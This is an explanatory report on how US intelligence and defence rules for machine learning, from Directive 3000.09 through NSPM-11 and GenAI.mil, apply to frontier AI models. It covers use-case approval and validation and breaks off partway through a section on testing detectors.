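# Which Rules for Machine Learning in Intelligence and Defence Agencies Still Work for Frontier AI Models

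## What rules did agencies write for machine learning, and what did they take for granted?

Intelligence and defence agencies in the United States were using machine learning, software that learns a task from examples, years before chatbots became widely available to the public. They used it to find objects in images, transcribe recorded speech, translate, and sort large volumes of material by likely interest. Between 2012 and 2020, officials wrote the first rules covering such software. The documents differ considerably in detail and legal weight, but their demands overlap: agencies should state what a system is for, test it before relying on it, have a person review its output, and keep records.

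The same agencies are now adopting a different kind of software. President Donald Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders them to make the most advanced AI models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". These models take instructions in ordinary language and will attempt almost any task a user can describe. Whether the older rules still work depends on what each one assumed about the software, and the drafters mostly left those assumptions unstated.

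Nearly all the documents come from the Department of Defense or the Intelligence Community. The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Here, "the Pentagon" means the department under either name. The Intelligence Community is the 18 US intelligence organisations coordinated by the Director of National Intelligence, whose office is known as ODNI. Some organisations, including the National Security Agency, belong to both.

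### The model the drafters had in mind

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 for work like marking vehicles in satellite images. To build a model that does this, people draw boxes around the vehicles in many thousands of pictures. A training program then runs the model on these pictures, compares its boxes with the ones people drew, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the difference. When the results stop improving, engineers freeze the parameters. Each frozen set is a model version, so training again on new pictures produces a new version.

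In use, the model takes a picture and returns a list of boxes, each with its position and a score for how likely it is to hold a vehicle. The agency picks a threshold and ignores every box that scores below it. The model does nothing else, so an analyst cannot ask it about smuggling. Analytic machine learning means models like this one, which engineers train for one fixed task, such as detecting, classifying, ranking or translating, and whose output has a set form.

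Testing such a model is mostly counting. For example, a set of test images might contain 1,000 vehicles. At one threshold the detector draws 950 boxes, 900 of them on real vehicles. Its recall, the share of real vehicles that it finds, is 900 out of 1,000, or 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, is 900 out of 950, or about 95 per cent. At a lower threshold it might draw 1,200 boxes, 960 of them correct, which raises recall to 96 per cent but reduces precision to 80 per cent. The better setting depends on the job. An analyst hunting for a mobile missile launcher will accept false alarms that an analyst estimating the traffic at a depot may not.

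For a detector, the rules depend on one another. Once the agency has named a purpose, it can decide which errors matter and choose a threshold, which gives testers something to measure. A reviewer can look at a box and usually see within seconds whether it contains a truck. An inspector can rerun the whole process from a record of the image, the model version, the threshold and the boxes.

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, is built differently. The developer, nearly always a private company, first trains it on an enormous amount of text, and usually images, to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably do what a user wants. The developer then trains it to follow instructions, using examples of requests with good responses and often ratings of the model's own attempts. This stage is called instruction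 tuning. The developer does not have to decide at either stage whether the model will look for vehicles or summarise cables, because the user can decide that later in a prompt. The prompt is the text and other material that the model receives at the time of use, including any standing instructions from the operator. Official documents more often use the wider term foundation model, which covers any broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

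The output has no set form either, and may be a translation, a table, an argument or working code. A developer can also connect the model to tools. When the model's output contains a request to search a database, for example, ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. A model that works through many such steps towards a goal is called an agent.

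At the 2020 launch of the Intelligence Community's AI ethics framework, an official named Souleles said that reports would still depend on people because software could count the aircraft on an enemy runway but could not explain why there were more or fewer than the day before (C4ISRNET, *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence*, 2020). This division of work between people and software relied on software being unable to answer that question. A frontier model will answer it, so the boundary has moved, but the model's fluent paragraph about exercises, maintenance or dispersal will look much the same whether or not the evidence supports it.

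The legal definition of AI covers both the vehicle detector and the frontier model. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the directive that governs AI across the Intelligence Community, takes its definition from a federal statute: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The White House used the same definition in NSPM-11. That memorandum mentions "frontier models" in its policy on adoption, but the term isn't among its eleven definitions. A rule for "AI" therefore applies on its face to both sorts of model, whatever its drafters had in mind.

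### The rules of 2012 to 2020

The oldest document is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed on 21 November 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists a week later. The directive aims to make failures rarer and less damaging, above all those that lead to unintended attacks. It lists causes of failure including human error, coding mistakes and enemy cyber attacks.

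Pentagon directives are orders to the whole department, so this one is binding, but it applies only where there is a weapon. It covers a vehicle detector wired into a munition that picks its own targets, but not the same detector when it sends its results to an analyst.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* presented the revision as evidence of responsible policy on both AI and autonomy, but the substance changed little. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, called it "not a major policy change" and, according to Breaking Defense, told reporters that the directive sets requirements for autonomous weapons without banning any particular one. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that commanders and operators must still use these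 weapons with appropriate care and within the law of war. An official added that AI would probably play a growing part in such systems, though not in all of them. The revised text also made AI in weapons subject to ethical principles that the department had adopted since the previous version.

Those principles date from February 2020, when Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, committed the department to AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Each principle is a sentence or two long and none sets out a procedure, so they have taken practical effect through the revised weapons directive and the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway.

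The standing of the five principles has since weakened. In January 2026 the department published a six-page strategy for speeding up its use of AI. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reported that the strategy leaves out the ethical use of AI and expresses suspicion of the idea of AI responsibility. This omission does not repeal the principles, and the White House did not name them in NSPM-11. They appear to remain policy, with little backing from senior leaders.

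The Intelligence Community published its own pair of documents on 23 July 2020. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020) announced that John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, had approved both. The shorter one, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, has six headings, including respect for the law, objectivity, security, and the use of human judgment where an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights. The principles state general norms for applying laws, executive orders and policies, but do not change or override them.

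The longer one, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), consists largely of questions for the people who buy, build or use an AI system. The questions cover the system's purpose, the law on its data, bias, testing, versions, documentation and maintenance. The framework says it is "not a checklist" and warns that parts of it will not apply in every case. It also calls itself a living document and invites comments, but the edition on the Community's website is still version 1.0, from June 2020.

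The document with the most detailed guidance on how agencies should handle machine learning was also, on its own, among the least binding. An agency that skipped one of its questions broke no rule unless another document made that question compulsory, as one did in January 2025.

### October 2024 to January 2025

By late 2024 officials were writing rules with general-purpose models in mind. On 24 October President Joe Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, a presidential instruction that bound the agencies it addressed. The White House (2024) predicted in the memorandum that more general AI systems might take over many functions until then served by "individual bespoke tools", which fairly describes the step from the vehicle detector to the frontier model. The White House published a companion document the same day, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National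 Security* (2024), which restricted certain uses of AI and set minimum risk practices for others.

"Interim Guidance for the IC Regarding the Acquisition and Use of Foundation AI Models" dates from November 2024. The U.S. Intelligence Community lists it on its public AI page, next to the 2020 documents and the 2024 framework. It is guidance to the 18 organisations, and the word "interim" suggests that its drafters expected something permanent to replace it.

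Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the more permanent text, Intelligence Community Directive 505, on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office for the second time. It required every intelligence organisation to name a chief AI officer, register its models, test and audit them, and keep an inventory of sensitive or restricted uses. Each organisation also had to build safeguards for privacy and civil liberties that included, "at a minimum", adherence to the Community's guidance on AI ethics, and the directive named the 2020 framework and principles as examples. This requirement made questions that had been advisory for four and a half years part of a binding order.

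The directive allows exceptions. An organisation may waive the minimum risk practices if it reports the waiver to the Community's chief AI officer within three days. The directive does not cover trials of a product before purchase. It also largely exempts any AI that the public can use free of charge, if the agency uses it unmodified and on the same terms as the public. This would include an analyst's lawful use of a free chatbot. Only the part of the directive on a risk management framework for the whole Community still applies in such cases.

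### NSPM-11 and its deadlines

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, "rescinds and replaces" Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". The White House said "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations had slowed adoption. The new policy has four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. It keeps testing and evaluation under assurance, and agency heads and commanders remain accountable for civil liberties.

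Like Memorandum 25, NSPM-11 binds the agencies as an instruction from the president, and its closing provisions state that it gives no one a right to enforce it in court. None of the documents in this history is a statute. Any binding force they have comes from within the executive branch, and the office that issued each document can withdraw it.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, accused the White House of "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The memorandum's text partly supports that reading. It does impose duties on reliability and lawful use, but they are general. It leaves the details of which uses need extra checks, and what a test must include, to further documents, most of them due within 90 days (3 September 2026) or 120 days (3 October).

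| What the White House ordered | Due | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Update of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | 3 September | No reissued text has appeared |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September | No policy has appeared |
| Classified annex | 3 September | Secret by design |
| Roadmap for computing power, with an AI test range | 3 September | Unclear |
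| Faster procurement of the newest models from several vendors | 3 October | A change to internal processes; no duty to publish |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with baseline security practices | 3 October | Unclear; White House review comes before publication |
| Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | 3 October | Unclear; publication only "where appropriate" |
| Company partnerships, data and model exchanges, a reserve of outside experts, a training curriculum | 3 October | Programmes more than documents; progress unclear |

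The top two rows matter most. Public attention went to the weapons directive, which NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described as a fairly obscure document at the centre of an argument over AI in military operations. In July, while the update was still pending, Tan's (2026) *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. The deadline passed in September without a public reissue, so the 2023 text is still the latest version outsiders can read.

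The missing governance policy was to have a wider reach, covering AI in all national security systems (the government's term for the computer systems behind intelligence, military command and weapons). It was to replace Memorandum 25 and its framework. The White House gave the job to the Office of Management and Budget and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body. A later White House memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, sets out how that committee works, but it deals with cybersecurity and does not supply the AI policy. The best public clue to the policy's contents is an instruction in NSPM-11 that it should match the rules for civilian agencies, set out in budget office memorandum M-25-21, as far as is appropriate. Nobody outside the government can tell how far that is.

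One current document, a notice on using AI with classified and other controlled material, does not depend on any of this. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees how the government classifies information, issued it on 30 March 2026 and presented it as guidance that pairs rapid adoption with "clear, responsible guardrails" (ISOO, 2026).

### Does Directive 505 still stand?

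No public document settles whether Directive 505 ceased to apply when Memorandum 25 did. The argument that it did depends on the words "associated guidance", which the White House did not define. ODNI wrote in the directive that the document "advances the goals and direction" of Memorandum 25 and of the companion framework, which associates it closely with both.

The evidence that the directive is still in force is stronger. Its listed authorities are the National Security Act of 1947, a section of the intelligence authorisation law for 2023 and a standing executive order on intelligence, but not Memorandum 25. The Trump administration had also already made technical amendments to the directive, some time after 20 January 2025, to bring it into line with new executive orders on diversity programmes. Officials would have had little reason to do this if they meant to discard it. The strongest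 evidence is another paragraph of NSPM-11, in which the White House told the heads of intelligence agencies to "update all relevant policies and guidance" once the new guidance came out. That order makes sense only if agency policies were still in place.

So the directive probably stands, but parts of it rely on two documents that are no longer in force. Its impact assessments must be consistent with Memorandum 25, and the Community's risk management framework must contain at least the restrictions and practices from the memorandum and its companion. Free public chatbots are more affected, because the risk framework is the only part of the directive that applies to them. The duties to register models, audit them and let staff reject their output do not depend on the memorandum and should be unaffected. The interim guidance of November 2024 is in a weaker position, because the White House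 rescinded guidance specifically, and it is unclear whether the interim guidance counts as "associated".

ODNI's online copy of Directive 505 has no note about NSPM-11, but this means little because the copy sits on an archived site that is no longer updated, according to the notice on ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*. Jay Clayton, the current Director of National Intelligence, could clear the matter up. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported on 5 October that Clayton would also lead a White House task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which puts its report at around the beginning of February 2027.

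### What the public cannot see

The published rules are only the most general part of a much larger set. In 2020 the U.S. Intelligence Community told staff to use the framework's questions alongside their own agency's procedures, which are mostly internal. Published rules are therefore good evidence of what senior officials wanted, but weak evidence of what an analyst has to do before using a model.

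Under Directive 505, almost every record that would show how the rules work stays within the Intelligence Community. ODNI made the model registry searchable for the Intelligence Community. Waivers go to the chief AI officer and then to the civil liberties office. The organisation's own personnel must be able to check audit results, and the civil liberties office reports on AI oversight to the Director of National Intelligence at least once a year. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an adversary who learned a detector's recall on camouflaged vehicles could work out how much camouflage it needed. But neither the directive nor the 2020 framework requires agencies to publish any test results, and outsiders cannot tell whether a rule works or is always waived.

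The newest arrangements with the companies that build the models are also partly secret. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of a new government process remain confidential. The process could influence how developers build advanced AI and how people use it.

The best recent evidence on compliance comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. On 14 October 2026 it published a report on the Pentagon's responsible AI programme, which grew out of the 2020 principles. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the findings. Of the 64 efforts listed in the 2022 pathway, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. The office responsible had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Its working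 council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials said other work had got in the way, including writing guidance on generative AI, the family of models that includes frontier models.

These programme figures show that the Pentagon had not finished setting up the processes for carrying out its own rules. They do not show whether any particular model went into use untested, or whether the 35 completed efforts changed anything for the people who operate the systems. There is no comparable public audit of the intelligence agencies.

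A policy's absence from the public record is therefore weak evidence that it does not exist. The governance policy due on 3 September may be in force on classified networks, or it may be late, and outsiders could not tell which.

### Seven assumptions

Outsiders can examine the rules' wording, which shows fairly well what the agencies expected the software to be like. Seven expectations recur.

- The system has one stated purpose, which officials can name before they approve it.
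- Its output takes a form that testers can score against known answers.
- A person is able to check the output, with the time and knowledge to spot a mistake.
- The model stays the same between tests, and records show which version produced what.
- Sensitive data sits in databases, where officials can find it, restrict access to it and delete it.
- The system advises, and a person acts.
- The agency controls its model, and can inspect, change or stop it.

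Several of these expectations are easy to see in the 2020 framework. The U.S. Intelligence Community wanted staff to name the goal for which they were creating the AI, choose measures such as precision and recall, designate an accountable human, and make sure that an auditor could tell which version was running at any moment. The expectation that software only advises is clearer in military documents. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a study of what AI means for the size of the armed forces, found that Pentagon strategy documents cast AI as support for personnel, with decisions left to military leaders and authorised staff. The expectation about databases is the least visible of the seven. It shows mainly in verbs such as "store", "retrieve" and "dispose of", which fit a file better than a set of trained parameters.

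The drafters were aware of these problems. In 2020 they asked what would follow if an outside company had built the model and kept its methods secret, and they foresaw that agencies would put old models to new uses. By January 2025 ODNI acknowledged that data does not always stay in its database, warning that a model might reveal or recreate classified data it had been exposed to.

Of these assumptions, NSPM-11 gives the most attention to control. The White House ordered agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system on which they depend without the government's knowledge and approval. Such an order is unnecessary for a detector that an agency trained itself and runs on its own machines. The memorandum is much less strict about the assumption of a single purpose. It asks for models "optimized for their intended use" and, in the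 same paragraph, for technologies that serve multiple missions wherever possible.

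## Does approving one use at a time work for a general-purpose model?

Approval by use case assumes that an AI system has one stated purpose. An agency approves the system for that purpose, which is called the use case. For example, an office might write down that it wants to use a detector to count vehicles at supply depots from satellite images. Someone would rate the risk, which is fairly low because a miscount would lead to a poor estimate. An official would then approve the detector for that purpose and list it in an inventory. After a set interval, someone would check whether the detector still does its job and whether that job has changed.

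If a second office wants to use the same detector to help pick targets for a strike, it has to start the approval process again, with its own purpose and risk rating, because a mistake in that use can kill people.

In its 2020 framework, the U.S. Intelligence Community asked staff to document what an AI system should and should not be used for, so that they could judge whether it suited "new purposes that were not originally envisioned". For a detector, this record fits on a page because the detector can't do most of the things it shouldn't be used for. An assistant built on a frontier model can do many more things, so its intended use would be something as broad as "office and analytical work", and the list of unsuitable uses would have to anticipate every unsuitable request a person might type.

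New uses of machine learning also used to take money and time. An office that wanted software to rank people by how suspicious they seemed had to find data, hire engineers and wait months, and budget officers and lawyers would probably ask what the software was for. Use-case approval depended on those delays. A general assistant removes them, because the office can request the same ranking with one sentence and a list of names.

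### Prohibited, high-impact and everything else

The most elaborate American version of use-case approval was the framework that accompanied Memorandum 25 in October 2024. The White House told agencies to review "each existing or planned use of AI" in national security systems and sort the uses by risk.

Nine uses of AI were prohibited. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They also could not take the human out of the loop for actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. Some of the bans were conditional. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if it had rigorously tested the system and the estimates were overseen by trained staff. It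 could circulate an intelligence report based solely on AI output if it warned readers of this.

A use was high-impact if the output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks, for example to national security, civil liberties or safety. The White House presumed seven kinds of activity to be high-impact whenever AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. They included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or insider threat, tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, and producing finished intelligence analysis solely with AI. A separate category covered decisions about the government's own staff, such as hiring, promotion and performance ratings.

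Before a high-impact use, an agency had to complete a set of minimum practices:

- It wrote down the intended purpose, the expected benefits and the risks, and showed that AI suited the task better than the alternatives.
- It tested the system in a realistic setting, which is a problem of its own for frontier models, and where practicable had someone outside the development team evaluate it for the planned use.
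- It trained operators on the specific use and on how the system was likely to fail, and took steps against over-reliance.
- It made particular people accountable, and kept monitoring the system once it was running.

The agency was not to use the AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. When AI affected staff, the agency also had to consult the workforce, tell people when AI had informed a decision against them, and offer an appeal to a human where practicable. For all other uses, the White House encouraged these practices but did not require them.

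Breaking Defense (2024) described the aim as regulating sensitive uses more than banning them. The categories did not depend on the kind of model. A vehicle detector and a chatbot were equally high-impact if an official relied on their output to make the same dangerous decision. The minimum practices became compulsory on 22 April 2025, 180 days after publication, and the White House rescinded Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. The practices were therefore binding for just over thirteen months, and GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general assistant platform, opened in the middle of that period.

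### Waivers, inventories and two exemptions

Only an agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices, for up to a year at a time, and the officer could not waive the prohibitions. The officer had to find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, would unacceptably impede critical operations, or would do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer also had to report each waiver to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days.

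The White House also ordered the Pentagon and ODNI to publish the number of waivers every year. That figure would have given outsiders a rough measure of how often agencies set the practices aside, but the duty to publish it ended when the framework did.

Each waiver had to rest on a "system-specific and context-specific risk assessment". The system and the context are easy to name for the depot detector, but a general assistant's context varies from user to user. A waiver for the assistant as a whole would therefore cover uses the officer had never considered.

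The framework's annual inventory covered only high-impact uses. ODNI's Directive 505 requires a slightly wider inventory from intelligence organisations, covering uses "under AI use restriction" and any waivers. They must give it to the Community's chief AI officer on request. The three-day deadline applies only to reporting each waiver that an organisation issues or renews. The White House had listed decisions about staff under use restrictions, so the directive's inventory probably includes them. Each organisation must also have a process for approving AI "for use or reuse" and ensuring that it suits the "given use case". Ordinary uses need no inventory entry. The separate model registry would show that an organisation had an assistant, but not necessarily what people did with it.

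Two exemptions complicate this, the first of which is for free public tools. The inventory duty is in the only part of the directive that still applies to these tools, so officials are supposed to list any restricted use of a free chatbot, even though their organisation need not approve, register or audit the chatbot. They may have no way of seeing that use.

The second exemption is for organisations that also belong to a larger department, as the National Security Agency belongs to the Pentagon. The directive does not apply to AI that the department provides, as long as staff do not use it for intelligence purposes and it does not run on the Intelligence Community's networks. An agency employee can ask the Pentagon's assistant for help with a job description without falling under the directive, but the directive applies if the employee then asks the same assistant about a foreign general's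 travel.

### One assistant, one working day

Suppose that, while both the 2024 framework and Directive 505 were in force, an analyst in an intelligence organisation could use an assistant that the organisation had approved for "general analytical and administrative support". In one day, the analyst asked it to translate a foreign ministry's cable, draft a junior colleague's annual appraisal and write code to merge two spreadsheets. The analyst then pasted in 200 names with notes on each person's travel and asked which of them deserved further scrutiny.

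| Task | Category | Would an inventory list it? | Who might notice the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the cable | Ordinary | No | Readers, if the translation carries the AI notice that Directive 505 normally requires |
| Drafting the appraisal | Affects staff, if the draft significantly shapes the rating | Not the framework's; probably the directive's | The colleague, if the analyst mentions it |
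| Writing the code | Ordinary | No | Anyone who reviews the code |
| Ranking the names | High-impact, if it significantly influences who becomes a suspect | It should appear in both | The analyst, and perhaps a supervisor |

The ranking is the most serious of the four. It should have had a written purpose, a realistic test and operator training before anyone tried it. But it took four minutes and nobody proposed it, so an official had nothing to assess. If the analyst also tells the model to pick people out solely because they attended a lawful protest, the use changes from high-impact to prohibited, again without involving anyone else.

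The analyst may also sincerely believe that no restriction applies, because the ranking only decides whose file to read first. But with 200 files and time to read only 20, the order largely determines who gets investigated. A lawyer would want to consider whether that makes the ranking "a principal basis" for a later decision, but here the analyst decides alone, probably without noticing the question.

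Under Directive 505, ODNI requires staff to understand the "appropriate use for each AI instance" and holds them accountable for keeping to it. Organisations must also have procedures for reporting misuse. These rules are reasonable, but they leave the analyst who has just chosen a use to classify it. An annual inventory would depend on analysts remembering what the assistant did months earlier. A log of prompts would help if the organisation keeps one and someone reviews it to classify the uses.

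The code is riskier than its row in the table suggests. If the analyst had asked for a script that scores travellers, that script would be a new system, and colleagues might run it for years without anyone having approved its purpose.

### How the Pentagon approved an assistant for three million people

The largest public test of approval is GenAI.mil, which gives the department's military personnel, civilians and contractors access to commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and ChatGPT and Grok joined at the end of August 2026. By then, the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to Fortune (2026).

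Officials' figures show very fast growth but are hard to reconcile. In *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, the Department of War counted a million users after two months. In June, DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) quoted Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, as saying that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. In September, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform at some point and about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The same week, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported a higher total. Mazol's daily figure is more believable than Michael's because Mazol separated regular users from everyone who had ever logged in. On any of these counts, officials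 could not have reviewed each use individually.

An agency can approve a general-purpose model for many uses and set conditions on what data users enter and how they handle the output. The clearest published example is the U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a message to the whole service dated 21 January. It authorised all Marines, civilian staff and contractors to use GenAI.mil immediately on government equipment. They could enter controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, but not classified information, health records or personally identifiable information. Users had to check any output before using it officially, and they were accountable for whatever they produced with it. A command that wanted a separate generative AI system first had to get approval from the Corps' deputy commandant for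 information.

These conditions cover who may use the platform, on what equipment and with what data, but hardly address what it may be used for. The message refers readers to other military guidance on generative AI but does not mention the 2024 framework or its restricted uses, although the framework was still in force that January.

The data rule handles the analyst's day better than one might expect. It would stop the appraisal and the ranking, since both contain personal information, and the cable if it were classified. A Marine can also follow the rule without deciding whether some output is "a principal basis" for anything. But it is an imprecise substitute for a rule on use, because it blocks a harmless letter containing a colleague's home address and allows a dangerous plan with no names in it.

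It may not last either. Harper reported Mazol's plan to put frontier models on the department's secret and top-secret networks and into its special access programmes, which have even tighter controls. The ban on classified information cannot apply on networks meant to hold it. Intelligence work would also make up a much larger share of what people did there.

Michael explained the approach by saying that "the same rules apply to your web browser". Staff can also reach forbidden material through a browser, and the department handles that with an acceptable-use policy rather than by approving each search. The comparison works well for looking things up or drafting a job description. It works less well for the ranking of 200 names, because a browser would find pages about those people and the analyst would still make the judgement.

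In the same remarks, Michael said the department did case studies of how people were using the platform, and that those uses then spread. One use was drafting a report to Congress, which took five hours instead of the 200 that staff had needed before. This reverses use-case approval, because the department releases the tool first and learns what people use it for afterwards. This is a sensible way to find good uses, but case studies are much less likely to find uses that employees would prefer not to disclose.

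By June, some 50,000 people had signed up for training, about one in thirty of the 1.5 million users Michael claimed, and there was a waiting list. The 2024 framework had required operators of high-impact AI to be trained on the specific use, but Michael was describing ordinary office work, so this does not show a breach. Still, most users had probably not taken the course that might have taught them to recognise a restricted use, though some may have learned elsewhere.

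The approval of ChatGPT followed the same pattern. In February, OpenAI said it was intended for tasks such as summarising policy documents, reviewing contracts and drafting compliance checklists. That is close to a statement of purpose, but users can ask for other things. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that months of security testing came before the launch. Such testing can show whether a product protects the data people put into it, but not whether a particular use is wise.

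Less is public about the intelligence agencies. John Ratcliffe, who approved the Intelligence Community's AI ethics framework in 2020, now runs the CIA and is reorganising it around AI. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) quotes him as saying "we're going to experiment, and then we're going to course correct as we go". The CIA may well have detailed internal conditions for its AI assistants, but nobody outside the agency can compare them with the questions in the 2020 framework.

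### What replaced the lists

NSPM-11 has no categories of high-impact use and no minimum practices for them. In place of the nine prohibitions, the White House stated that national security agencies must not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Agency heads and commanders are responsible for compliance.

Two of the nine lost prohibitions banned only acts that were, and remain, unlawful, such as unlawfully disadvantaging someone because of race or religion. The bigger change is to conduct that the law may permit, such as circulating a report written entirely by AI without telling the reader. No published presidential rule now prohibits this, although Directive 505 still restricts it within the Intelligence Community if the directive stands. The 2024 restrictions may also survive in the Community's own risk management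 framework, if officials had already copied them into it.

EPIC objected that the White House had removed a framework of concrete steps and supplied nothing comparable. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate, more favourable assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz. Horowitz, who had overseen the 2023 revision of the weapons directive, saw "more continuity than change" and thought it right to keep commanders answerable for how their people use AI, but doubted whether others would trust this White House to carry out the policy. EPIC has the stronger argument on the narrow point, because a commander can be accountable for a use only after learning of it, and the duty to sort and list uses was one of the few ways commanders could do so.

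The White House did order a successor, a governance policy for national security systems that is still unpublished. The policy must include "implementation and reporting requirements", which could include inventories, and must match the civilian rules where appropriate. The Office of Management and Budget set those rules in memorandum M-25-21, which replaced an earlier civilian memorandum that the 2024 framework had drawn on. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists risk management for high-impact AI among the memorandum's main requirements. If the new policy follows the memorandum, national security systems will again have a category of high-impact use in some form.

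Which of the two sets of rules applies to a system depends on how it is used. Federal law generally does not count unclassified systems for routine administration, such as payroll, as national security systems. A general assistant does both routine and sensitive work, so the drafters will have to decide whether to choose its rules based on its most sensitive use, the network it runs on, or each individual prompt.

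The UK Ministry of Defence relies more on named people than on lists. Its November 2024 directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, applies the ministry's five ethical principles for AI throughout a system's life. Defence organisations appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, and project teams assess the ethical risks of their plans. This helps with a general assistant because someone other than the user is responsible for uses that no project team foresaw, although the officer still has to find out about those uses.

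### Whether harm depends on the use

The argument for keeping use-based rules is that the harm depends on the use. The same model may mistranslate a word in two cables, causing brief embarrassment in one case and a wrongful detention in the other. A rule about the model alone would have to either forbid much harmless work or permit dangerous work too. The 2024 definition of high-impact use also needed no rewriting for chatbots, because it was based on what officials did with an output, regardless of how the software had produced it.

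Critics can respond that the old procedure relied on somebody other than the user reviewing the purpose before use, and a chat box has no such step. The detector also could not be used for some unapproved purposes, because an analyst could not have made it rank names. A frontier model's approved purpose is only written in a document, and the model will attempt other tasks unless the developer or the agency has restricted it.

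Officials can still say which uses are dangerous, but they can no longer expect people to propose those uses in advance. The check therefore has to move to a point where someone other than the user is involved, such as a formal decision. For example, an office that adds people to a watchlist can require every nomination to state whether AI helped select the name, whichever model the analyst used, including a free public one. This rule depends on honest answers, and it misses harm that occurs without a formal decision, such as months of extra attention to someone who was merely near the top of a list.

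Agencies could also approve each connection between a model and a data source. The U.S. Marine Corps planned to link GenAI.mil to its own data sources and to other military systems. Somebody has to request and build each link, so an official can ask what it is for. But an analyst can avoid this check by pasting in 200 names by hand. Software could screen prompts for restricted uses, but requests to rank names for a promotion board, a seating plan or an investigation can look much the same.

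A shortage of computing capacity may push the Pentagon in this direction, regardless of any concern for civil liberties. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department was short of capacity and had to make sure its models were "fit for purpose" and the right size for the job. To do that, it would have to know what each model will be used for.

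The agents that staff build for themselves are the most promising place to start, because an agent customised for a task, unlike an open chat, has instructions that describe the task. The Department of War (2026) reported that personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of these agents in the platform's first six months. At an hour each, reviewing 100,000 of them would take about fifty people a year. The department could instead have software sort the instructions by the 2024 categories and send the few that mention suspects or staff ratings to a person.

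## Can a frontier model be validated the way an image classifier is?

Giving a model one defined job, as staff do when they build agents on GenAI.mil, also makes it easier to test. Validation means testing whether a model performs well enough for its intended use under realistic conditions. Testers have a well-understood procedure for validating image detectors, and they can use it on a frontier model if the model has a fixed task and they can mark each answer right or wrong. Sorting messages by whether they mention a missile test would meet both conditions, but most of what people ask of a general assistant would not.

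### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose an agency wants a detector for mobile missile launchers. Testers gather satellite images not used in training, cut them into tiles, and have experienced analysts label whether each tile contains a launcher. The tiles need to resemble the images the detector will process in use, with the same sensors and terrain, both winter and summer scenes, and launchers both under netting and in the open. The testers then run the detector at a chosen threshold and compare its alerts with the labels.

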